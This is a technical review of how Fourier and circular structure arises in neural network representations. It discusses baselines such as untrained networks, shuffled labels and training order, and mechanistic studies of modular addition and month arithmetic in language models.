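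The same problem arises in one dimension with raw counts, where a number may be frequent because it is small or because it is round. In the British National Corpus, 3 occurs 98,035 times and 100 occurs 14,819 times. On their project page, Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes a weak diagnostic, since a spike may reflect the training text more than the model.

### Learning from addition alone

Periodic counts can't explain every spike. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition problems. The operands came from random sampling or a complete list of pairs, so round numbers were not overrepresented.

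When the numbers had up to nine digits, both optimisers produced spectra with sharp spikes at the expected periods, and linear probes decoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. A circular probe, which projects the vectors onto a circle, identified the last digit of 84% of the test numbers. When every operand and sum had at most three digits, the spectra varied between runs, the linear probes stayed near chance and the circular probe reached only 11%.

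The difference comes from the tokeniser, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits, each a token from 0 to 999. To add 734 and 512, for example, the model must write 1,246 as the tokens 1 and 246. The last token is the sum modulo 1,000, or the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,000. Higher groups follow the same rule, with a possible carry of 1. The numbers behave like points on a ring of 1,000, and the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 each fit around it a whole number of times.

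If every sum is below 1,000, none wraps around. The same examples would be correct for addition modulo 1,111, so the training data don't determine the modulus. With AdamW, one run learned to solve new sums only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and another never did. The lack of wraparound also explains why Zhou and colleagues' network trained from scratch had no spikes, since all its sums fitted in a single token.

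A further experiment supports this explanation by changing the tokeniser but not the task. On six-digit addition, the model learned the spikes and remainders when each token held up to three digits, but learned neither when a token could hold all six.

The base of the number system matters too. Training in base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, while training in base 16 produced spikes at arbitrary frequencies and left the probes at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how each base factors. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and 15 splits into 3 and 5, but 16 has no such split. This explains which remainders were useful to the model, but it can't be the whole reason base 16 failed, because networks trained on addition modulo 113, which is prime and so doesn't split either, do learn to place numbers on a circle.

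### What a readable remainder leaves open

Fu and colleagues applied the stricter test by probing eight pre-trained large language models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. All eight passed easily on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, with scores above 98. For division by 7, seven scored near or below chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. Peaks in the raw counts probably don't explain that result, because Pajot and colleagues found no preference for multiples of seven. The model could have learned these remainders from the contexts in which numbers appear or from arithmetic in its training text, and the probe doesn't distinguish between the two.

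A low score does not mean that the information is missing, either. The 300-million-parameter transformer had a κ of 85.4 for last digits but only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so converting the first probe's answers to remainders would give a κ of at least 83.5. The remainder probe scores lower because a linear probe has to group 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, and the vectors for those digits need not lie close together.

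A readable remainder also doesn't show that a model uses it. Word2vec scored well above chance, but it never adds numbers and has no later layers that could use the remainder. When Fu and colleagues trained their models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the one pre-trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one whose numbers had been drawn independently. This suggests that the structure is useful, but the first model had also learned other things about numbers from the text, such as which are larger.

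Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues find in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different model families have equivalent, broadly interchangeable wave-like number vectors. Shared training text and similar tokenisers could produce this agreement even if the models add in different ways. Feucht and colleagues point out that the features probes find do not always affect a model's output, so they also change the Fourier features inside a running model and observe its answers.

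## Untrained networks and shuffled labels as baselines

Word counts and number frequencies are baselines that don't use a network. Other baselines use a network that hasn't learned the task, either because its weights are random or because it was trained on labels unrelated to its inputs. Both kinds of network can still produce Fourier structure, because random weights pass on the geometry of the inputs and a network trained on random labels can still adapt to its inputs.

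### A random layer keeps the circle

In a layer of m neurons with random weights, neuron j computes the inner product of its weight vector wⱼ with the input and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The inner product of the layer's outputs for inputs x and y, divided by m, is an average over neurons, so it approaches its expected value over random weight vectors as m grows. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero, each weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the expected value depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them.

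For inputs of length 1, with the outputs rescaled to length 1 as well, *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) gives the formula

κ(u) = (1/π) · [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)],

where u is the similarity of the inputs and κ(u) that of the outputs. Pairs with equal similarity before the layer have equal similarity after it. A circulant Gram matrix therefore stays circulant, its eigenvectors are still the Fourier modes, and only the eigenvalues change.

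For the seven weekdays, the formula gives these results:

| | 1 day apart | 2 days apart | 3 days apart | First pair's share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61.6% |
| After 1 random layer | 0.609 | 0.425 | 0.370 | 56.6% |
| After 10 random layers | 0.898 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 43.4% |

The PCA plot is a regular heptagon in calendar order in all three rows. The last row is the result of applying κ ten times. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) describes this use of the formula for deep networks and extends the analysis to other weight distributions.

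ReLU outputs are never negative, so each layer pushes all similarities towards 1 and closer to one another. As layers are added, the first pair's share of the variance falls towards a third, its value when all frequencies have equal variance. This complicates the comparison with a trained network. Suppose the first pair holds 60% of the variance in a trained ten-layer network. That is well above the untrained copy's 43%, but the inputs already had 61.6%, so training may only have stopped the layers from reducing the share. Residual connections also slow this reduction, because they add each layer's input back to its output.

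According to *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020), most other activation functions require inputs of equal length for the output similarity to depend only on the input similarity. A circulant Gram matrix guarantees equal lengths, because all its diagonal entries are the same. The network receives the raw vectors, so the raw Gram matrix has to be circulant, not just the centred one.

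The layer also has to be wide. *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions* (2021) proves that the inner products in a wide random ReLU layer are close to the formula with high probability. In the weekday example with 100 neurons, the entries of the output table would have standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.22, while the similarities at two days and three days differ by only 0.055. With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviations are a tenth as large. An untrained baseline that is narrower than the trained network can therefore fail to show a circle just because of noise.

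### Tokens that start out unrelated

A language model's inputs have no such geometry. In the simplest scheme, *one-hot* coding, each token has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so the similarity of any two different tokens is zero. A random ReLU layer changes each of these zeros to κ(0) = 0.318. All non-constant modes still have the same eigenvalue, and no fixed function of similarity could make their eigenvalues differ.

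Untrained language models usually give each token a random vector. This has nearly the same effect, since random vectors with many features are almost perpendicular. If number tokens have 1,024 random features each, the power at a given frequency typically differs from the average by about 3%. An untrained model's number tokens therefore have no spike in power at period 10, and its month tokens don't form a circle.

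A trained model will easily beat the untrained baseline. The comparison shows that training produced the circle, but not how. According to Karkada and colleagues, the months form a circle because of co-occurrence counts in the text. The untrained model has not been trained on that text, so a model that learned only those counts would also beat the baseline.

An untrained network is a much stronger baseline when the inputs already describe the items. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to a network that designs molecules and to an untrained copy. For 32,054 molecules, every probe score from the untrained copy was within 0.036 of the trained network's. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Both networks received the same descriptions of the atoms, and the random layers preserved enough of that information for the probes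 to score similarly.

Some language inputs share tokens, which can give an untrained network periodic structure. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so at the last token all years ending in 5 start from the same vector. In an untrained copy, the Fourier spectrum across years would therefore have spikes at periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 years, even though the ten digit vectors are random.

A more informative baseline keeps the trained token vectors and randomises all the weights above them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) did this with the language model ELMo, replacing those weights with random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without stretching them. If the token vectors for the months already lie on a circle, random layers will preserve the circle, so finding it in layer 12 is not evidence that layers 1 to 12 use it to compute anything.

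### Waves built into the architecture

When the items are places in an image or positions in a text, the architecture itself can make their similarity depend on separation.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Let the filter have weights w(a), so that its output at position i is y(i) = Σ w(a) x(i + a). If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the expected product of the outputs at positions i and i + δ is

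σ² · Σ x(i + a) x(i + a + δ), with the sum running over the filter's positions a.

The mixed terms vanish because different weights are uncorrelated. The remaining terms, averaged over positions, add up to the input's similarity to itself at separation δ, multiplied by the number of weights. Many random filters together therefore have the same kernel as the image.

*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) measured the spatial correlation of first-layer outputs before and after training. Across 100 random initialisations, it was almost identical to that of the pixels, staying above 0.5 at a distance of ten pixels. Training reduced it to about 0.2. In this case, the low-frequency Fourier modes were stronger in the untrained network than in the trained one.

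*Pooling*, which averages over neighbouring positions, itself adds similarity between nearby positions. For pooling over ω positions on a ring, *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) derives a circulant matrix whose entries are 1 − d/ω for positions d steps apart, falling to zero at d = ω. Smoothing pure noise produced the same triangular kernel in the section on sinusoidal components.

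The original transformer's vector for position t contains sin(ωt) and cos(ωt) for a fixed set of frequencies ω. Because cos(ωs)cos(ωt) + sin(ωs)sin(ωt) = cos(ω(s − t)), the inner product of the vectors for positions s and t depends only on s − t. The Gram matrix over positions is therefore Toeplitz before training.

Even without position vectors, a language model can have principal components that are waves over token positions. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With small random weights, attention is nearly uniform, so its output at position t is roughly the average of the vectors at positions 1 to t. If those vectors are independent and equally long, the cosine similarity of the outputs at positions s and t, with s before t, is √(s/t). This is an exponential kernel in the logarithm of position, so the components oscillate quickly at the start of a text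 and slowly later on. An untrained copy of the model is therefore the first baseline to check when waves over token positions are found.

### Building the random network

"Untrained" can mean several things. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared four alternatives to the trained Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

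- the developers' own initial weights, saved before the first training step;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise as the input vector each time a token occurs.

The researchers fitted sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features that are each rarely active. They then had another language model describe each feature, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, the first three alternatives scored about as well as the trained model, and only the last was near chance. Giving each token a consistent vector was enough for a good score. However, the trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers, while those in the random models stayed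 tied to one or a few.

On several measures, the networks with matched variance resembled the trained model more closely than the initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. In a network with residual connections, this size determines how much each layer changes its input. If the random weights are too small, the network mostly copies its input vectors, and any circle in them survives almost unchanged. It is therefore safer to report results for both the initial scale and the trained scale.

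*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) specifies random networks with a weight standard deviation of 0.02, biases of zero and normalisation weights of one, and uses three random seeds. It also scales the signals it injects to the typical vector length in each network. For Fourier spectra, the equivalent is to divide each spectrum by its total power before comparing networks.

Three seeds are enough to spot a large difference but too few for a significance test, because the p-value can't go below 1/4. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 seeds. Untrained networks take little compute to produce, so there is not much reason to stop at three.

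The seeds also give the right value to compare against, which may be well above chance. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), where chance is 0.5, a procedure for finding interpretable features scored 0.801 on the trained model Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a random copy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists less drastic alternatives, such as re-randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, or applying a random rotation to the representation. The rotation is no use for testing a circle because it leaves every inner product unchanged, so the PCA plot and the power at every frequency stay the same.

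### Three ways to shuffle labels

"Shuffled labels" can mean renaming the items, refitting a probe to the shuffled labels, or retraining the network on them. Renaming the items is the permutation null described earlier, which tests only whether the order of the items matters.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the labels in the probe's training set and refits the probe, leaving the network's vectors and the test labels unchanged. The probe should then perform at chance. If it does better, the procedure has a flaw, such as a score that rewards guessing the most common label.

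A *control task*, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) attributes to Hewitt and Liang, gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in training and testing. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a probe predicts the season from the names of months in thousands of sentences. The same twelve months occur in training and testing, so the probe could probably learn any assignment of months to seasons, and high accuracy would be little evidence that the months are arranged in a circle. The last-digit probes in the previous section avoided this problem because they were tested on numbers that were not in their training data.

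*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. A control task gives "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb, which makes the task easier than the real one in that respect.

A probe can pass a shuffled-label test and still mislead. For tasks that compare two numbers, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes fitted to shuffled labels scored below 0.56, close to chance, so the real probes passed this test. But probes fitted to the correct labels already scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on an untrained model. The same numbers appeared in fitting and testing, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token alone. The shuffling test showed that the vectors were related to the labels, but the untrained model was needed to show that training had not created this relation.

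Retraining the network on shuffled labels takes far more compute. It keeps the inputs, the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples per label, but destroys the relation between inputs and correct answers. This works well for image classifiers because the images stay intact. In a language model the next token is the label, so shuffling labels destroys most of the text's regularities at once. Selective changes to the text, like those Fu and colleagues made, are more informative.

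### What random labels teach a network

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proved that training on random labels aligns a network's first-layer weights with the principal components of its inputs. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs with mean zero and initial weights with no preferred direction.

The proof uses symmetry. If each input is written as its scores on the principal components, flipping the sign of score i in every input leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, and the labels are still unrelated to the inputs. Flipping entry i of every initial weight vector also leaves the distribution of those vectors unchanged. A first-layer neuron responds only to the inner product w·x, which stays the same when both signs flip, so training proceeds as before except that entry i of each weight vector has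 the opposite sign. The trained weights therefore have the same distribution with and without the flip, so for any j ≠ i the average of wᵢwⱼ equals its own negative and must be zero. This makes the weights' covariance matrix diagonal in the basis of the data's principal components. If several components have equal variance, the same argument works for any rotation among them, so the weights also have equal variance along them.

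When the inputs are translation-invariant on a ring, the principal components of both the inputs and the trained weights are Fourier modes. A network can therefore acquire Fourier structure in its weights even when it is trained on labels that contain no information.

The theorem concerns the covariance across many neurons, ideally from several training runs, so a single filter can be any mixture of the modes and need not look like a wave. Real images are not normally distributed, but Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with both true and random labels. They explain the result for true labels by noting that a patch of 3 × 3 pixels carries almost no information about what an image shows.

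The strength of the weights along a component depends on the data's variance along that component. In the experiments, the strength increased with variance up to a point and then decreased, so the strongest frequency in the weights need not be the strongest in the data.

The aligned weights often helped networks trained on random labels learn a new task faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the weights were rescaled to their initial size. In a small network, drawing new first-layer filters at random from the learned covariance matrix produced almost all of this speedup. Faster learning is therefore not evidence that the first network had learned anything about objects. In some settings, training on random labels hurt learning on the new task, because neurons in later layers had become so specialised that many no longer responded to new images.

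### Findings since 2020

Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly first-layer filters respond to each principal component of image patches. They trained the network VGG11 on three datasets, with true labels and with random labels. The two response profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, while the correlation between the random-label profile and the initial weights was between 0.03 and 0.14. With only an untrained network as a baseline, a researcher would have attributed the profile to training and might have concluded that it appears because intermediate frequencies are best for recognising objects. That cannot be the reason, because the profile also appears with random labels. Freezing the first layer at its random initial weights also hardly changed the accuracy of deep networks, so they did not need the profile.

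For a simple linear network whose labels are uncorrelated with the patches, they derived the strength along a component after t training steps. Apart from a small random term, it is proportional to

[1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ]/λ,

where λ² is the variance of the patches along the component and η is the learning rate. If ηλ²t is small, this is approximately ηtλ, which grows with λ. If it is large, the result is close to 1/λ, which shrinks. At any given time the strength therefore rises and then falls with λ, as in the earlier experiments. The formula also fits the profiles of nonlinear networks closely.

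Training on random labels can also destroy structure. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared one-hidden-layer networks trained on random labels with untrained ones, using images of handwritten digits. When the networks had many more parameters than there were training images, those trained on random labels had less informative representations than the untrained ones, and classifiers built on the random-label representations recognised digits less accurately. If a circle is missing after random-label training, memorising the labels may have erased it.

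The amount of training matters too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers align with each other early in random-label training, but that this alignment later disappears, while with true labels it persists. A comparison at a single checkpoint could therefore either show this difference between true and random labels or miss it, depending on when the checkpoint was taken.

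A baseline network trained on random labels should fit them about as well as the original network fits the true labels. Otherwise, differences between the two networks may only reflect how far training got. Some networks hardly learn random labels. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) restates the alignment theorem and uses random labels to adapt language models to images. In its experiments, a GPT-2 network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 fitted 98.7% of the true training labels but only 34.2% of fully random ones. With weights from language pre-training, it fitted 93.9% of the random labels.

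Networks also appear to learn covariances first when the labels are true. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* trained a small network to tell images of cotton from images of lace, then tested it on images that combined the wave strengths of one class with the phases of the other. Early in training, the mixing made little difference to the network's performance, so it was relying on wave strengths, which determine the covariances. Later it did worse on the mixed images than on unmixed ones, which means it had begun to use phases, a change that PCA would miss.

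### The order of the training examples

None of these baselines changes the order of the training examples. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) showed that a fixed order can determine which frequencies a network learns.

The task was addition modulo 9,973. A small transformer trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four runs used the same pairs and the same initial weights, and differed only in the order of the pairs:

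| Order of the pairs | Strongest early frequency in the number vectors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder modulo 99, then by the number itself | 101 | 99.5% after 487 passes through the data |
| One random order, repeated in every pass | 2,205 | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| New random order in every pass | No clear peak | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | No clear peak | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

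In the order based on remainders, successive first numbers are usually 99 apart. The network processed 256 pairs at a time, which covers eight or nine such numbers. A wave with a period of about 99 is at nearly the same point in its cycle for all of them. Its frequency is about 9,973/99, or 100.7, close to the observed frequency of 101. The frequencies 202, 404 and 808 appeared later in training.

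Order matters because each training step changes the parameters on which the next step acts. Let θ be the parameters, η the learning rate and L_A and L_B the errors on two successive batches. After a step on A, the gradient for B is approximately

∇L_B(θ) − η H_B(θ) ∇L_A(θ),

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B. The last term depends on which batch came before. With a new order in every pass, these terms mostly cancel over time, but in a repeated order they can add up.

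The result for 101 is well supported, because it was the strongest frequency for all six random seeds, even though each seed gave different initial weights and pairs. One of the six networks never learned to add reliably, so a network can have this frequency without being able to add reliably. The result for 2,205 comes from one random order. The order must explain why it differs from 101, since the two runs were otherwise identical, but LeDoux did not repeat the same random order with other initial weights.

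The effect shrinks when examples are plentiful. For addition modulo 97 with about a quarter of all pairs, training succeeded with all three orders that weren't sorted by answer. It took 253 passes with a new order in every pass and 230 with the fixed orders. With weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the gap widened, with a new order in every pass taking 1,776 passes and the fixed orders taking 1,206 and 1,375. Language models usually see much of their text only once, so the result may not carry over to them.

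The experiment suggests a simple control for any network trained with a repeated order. The control is to retrain the network twice on the same examples, once with the same initial weights in a different order, and once with different initial weights in the same order. If the dominant frequency changes only with the order, the order determined it, though the task may still explain why the network uses waves at all.

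### Choosing among the baselines

In this table, a pattern "survives" if it also appears in the baseline.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | If the pattern survives | If the pattern disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed items | The vectors | The items' order | The order is irrelevant to it | The order matters, perhaps only because neighbours are alike |
| Matched kernel | Average similarity at each separation | All other regularities | Similarity by separation is enough | The data contain excess structure |
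| Shuffled probe labels | The vectors and the probe | The link between vectors and labels | The probe or its score is faulty | The vectors are related to the labels, with or without training |
| Input statistics | Pixel values or word counts | The network | The data suffice, and the network may have copied them | The cause is in the network or in a statistic the baseline omits |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | All training | Training was not needed | Training was needed, perhaps only to absorb the data's statistics |
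| Trained token vectors, random layers above | What the token vectors learned | What later layers learned | Later layers need not have learned anything to show it | Trained later layers preserve or create it |
| Training on shuffled labels | Inputs, architecture and training procedure | The link between inputs and answers | Correct answers were not needed | Correct answers matter, or memorising random ones erased it |
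| Retraining on altered text | All but the altered regularity | One chosen regularity | That regularity was not necessary | That regularity was necessary in this setting |
| New training order | Examples and initial weights | The original order | The order did not select the frequency | The order helped to select the frequency |

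## What would show that a network computes with its Fourier structure

A circle can pass every test in that table without affecting the network's answers. The clearest evidence that a network uses its circles comes from *modular addition*, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number P.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. They encoded each number as a one-hot vector and trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called *grokking*.

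As the previous section explained, neither one-hot inputs nor random token vectors favour any of the 56 non-zero frequencies. Random labels would not favour one either, because swapping any two numbers throughout would leave the problem statistically unchanged. After training on correct sums, only six frequencies had appreciable power in the token vectors, which is excess structure relative to all three baselines. The later parts of the network used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

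### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network uses these frequencies. For each one, let w = 2πk/P.

1. The token vectors supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which place each number on a circle.
2. Attention and the layer of neurons after it (the *MLP*) combine them using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.
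4. The network adds these values over its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because each wave returns to the same point after 113 numbers. Several frequencies are useful because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.40, and the correct answer scores 5.

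Nanda and colleagues also found evidence in the network's intermediate steps. The output weights read ten directions in the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted wave of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in activity along each direction. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 lowered the error on new pairs.

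Other networks solve the task differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use three to eight frequencies, while networks with a single MLP layer use all of them, about P/2. Networks whose circles look the same can also use different algorithms. In a rival method called Pizza, the network averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the angle w(a + b)/2, and the MLP then doubles the angle. The average shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the two methods give different scores for such pairs.

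### Why neurons settle on one frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network with 512 neurons and modulus P = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. A neuron's input weights followed cos(wa + φ) and its output weights followed cos(wc + ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input, as in their theory. The square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight gives

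½ cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ),

plus a term that varies with φ. The expression peaks at c = a + b only if ψ = 2φ. The square also produces false signals. Two of them, ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) and ¼ cos(w(2b − c)), do not depend on φ. The rest do, and they cancel when the phases of many neurons are spread evenly round the circle. With every frequency equally represented, the total score has a peak at a + b and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, so the correct answer wins.

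Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive how these waves grow during training. Let u, v and z be complex numbers giving the strength and phase of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, b and the answer. While the weights are small,

du/dt ≈ C z v* − λu, dv/dt ≈ C z u* − λv and dz/dt ≈ C u v − λz,

where the star reverses the sign of a phase, C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The product uv has a phase equal to the sum of the phases of u and v, so training pulls the output phase towards that sum. If the neuron uses the same weights for both inputs, the sum is 2φ.

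The equations also explain why one frequency comes to dominate. If all three strengths equal x and the phases are aligned, then dx/dt = Cx² − λx, so the wave grows only if x starts above λ/C. Without decay, a wave that starts 10% stronger than another would grow without limit in the time the weaker one takes to grow elevenfold. The approximation fails before then, but the stronger wave already dominates when it does.

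Weight decay matters in practice too. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data with 10% of the labels wrong. Without decay, the network fitted every training example but scored 0% on new pairs. With a decay of 0.0001, it scored almost 100% on both the training examples and new pairs. At 0.001, training failed to converge.

### Does the task already favour waves?

These waves are arguably as predictable as those in a circle of months. Raising a by one always moves the answer one step round the ring, so the task has a shift symmetry even though the one-hot inputs do not single it out. Wang and colleagues show that, for a fixed a, the table linking b to the answer is a shift matrix, and all such matrices have the Fourier modes as eigenvectors. The training data should therefore produce a Fourier basis, so finding one is weak evidence of an algorithm.

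However, the symmetry does not select frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we rename every number n as 3n modulo 113, every correct sum remains correct, but a wave of frequency 14 becomes one of frequency 33. Because 113 is prime, some renaming of this kind turns any non-zero frequency into any other. The full addition table therefore does not distinguish among the 56 frequencies, so the selection must depend on something else, such as the initial weights, the sample of training pairs or their order.

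*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a theorem about two-layer networks with squared activations trained on a complete table. For modular addition, each neuron ends with a single frequency, and every frequency is equally likely. A neuron's final frequency is almost always the one that dominated its initial weights.

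Other encodings can favour a frequency. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) find in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that networks learn the Fourier features of modular addition in decreasing order of coefficient magnitude. If each number were encoded as a shifted copy of an uneven pattern, the network would learn the strongest wave in that pattern first, so its choice of frequency would come from the encoding.

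Phase alignment is better evidence of computation than the choice of frequency. Shift symmetry allows random output phases as well as aligned ones. Giving every neuron a random output phase would leave the power spectrum unchanged, but the network would no longer add correctly.

### A dead neuron and square waves

Training on modular addition does not guarantee even a Fourier basis. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers one ReLU neuron that initially responds only to the pair (0, 0). Its output weight for the correct answer is lower than for the others, so training reduces its response to zero, after which the neuron receives no further updates. Its weights are then constant except at the number 0, and a single spike has equal power at every frequency. For P = 113, each frequency holds 1.8% of the non-constant power.

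Nearby starting points lead to similar failures, so this happens with positive probability. In another construction, the neuron stays active but memorises a single pair. Both results are consistent with the theorem above, because its squared activations have no region where a neuron switches off. The proofs concern a single neuron, which can't learn the whole addition table, and they assume no weight decay. They still show that the task's symmetry alone doesn't force every neuron to have a single frequency.

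The waves need not be sines either. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on addition modulo 97. Most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, which jumps between a high and a low value. A square wave has 81% of its power at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it. In each of these neurons, the weights for a, b and the answer still shared a main frequency, and the output phase still equalled the sum of the input phases.

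Swaroop built networks by hand with 256 ReLU neurons, which reached 98.5% accuracy with square input waves and cosine output waves, against 97.9% with cosines throughout. With squared activations and 64 neurons, cosines did much better, at 95.6% against 80.2%. Which waveform works best therefore depends on the activation function as well as the task.

Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels wrong, and they answered only 0.40% of new pairs correctly. He then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves, keeping its main frequency and phases, and accuracy rose to 95.8%. As a control, he applied the same procedure to random weights. The failed networks contained the frequencies and phases needed for addition, but the rest of their weights prevented them from giving correct answers. Recovering an algorithm from a network's weights therefore does not show that the network's answers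 come from it.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a helix to the vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, then tested the fit by *activation patching*, which inserts a vector from one run of a model into another. For example, the model reads a problem with the wrong first number, and the researchers replace that number's vector with the helix's prediction for the right one. The score measures how much this raises the model's output for the right answer. The best scores over GPT-J's layers were:

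| Inserted vector | a + b | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real vector | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Fitted circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix did better than nine principal components, even though those components retain the most variance that nine directions can. The waves therefore contain more information relevant to addition than their share of the variance suggests. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect. The principal components did better on the other two tasks, so the helix does not completely describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

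The model's representation of the sum also contains the waves. GPT-J's MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for a + b at the final token, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, inserting this nine-parameter helix worked better than inserting 27 principal components. But the researchers could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines in step 2, and the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama.

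A table of last digits could explain part of these results. The helix includes three of the five periods that make up any pattern of last digits, so it would preserve much of the information needed to use such a table. GPT-J's mistakes fit either account. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high.

So the helix is present, and addition depends on it. Its origin is less certain, because how often each number appears in ordinary text is enough to produce spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, though not to make remainders readable.

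### How Llama adds months

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around a circle of months, from August to February. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method.

The model's errors are an early clue to whether it computes on a circle, where passing December is no harder than passing June. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was larger. For hours of the day, the figures were 100% and 61%.

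The circle is also missing where the sum takes place. Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces whose contents could be swapped between two questions to change the answer as expected. At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months to add separately. After that MLP, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could swap the answer. They could reliably detect a circle for the answer at that token only from layers 22 to 25. The starting month's circle was visible throughout, but at the month's own token.

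To see what layer 18 had computed, the researchers moved its output from month questions into ordinary addition problems. More than 60% of the time, the model then gave the sum of the month's number and the offset, or that sum plus 100. For example, "Six months after August" produced 14 or 114. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, whereas a circle of months would give both sums the same position.

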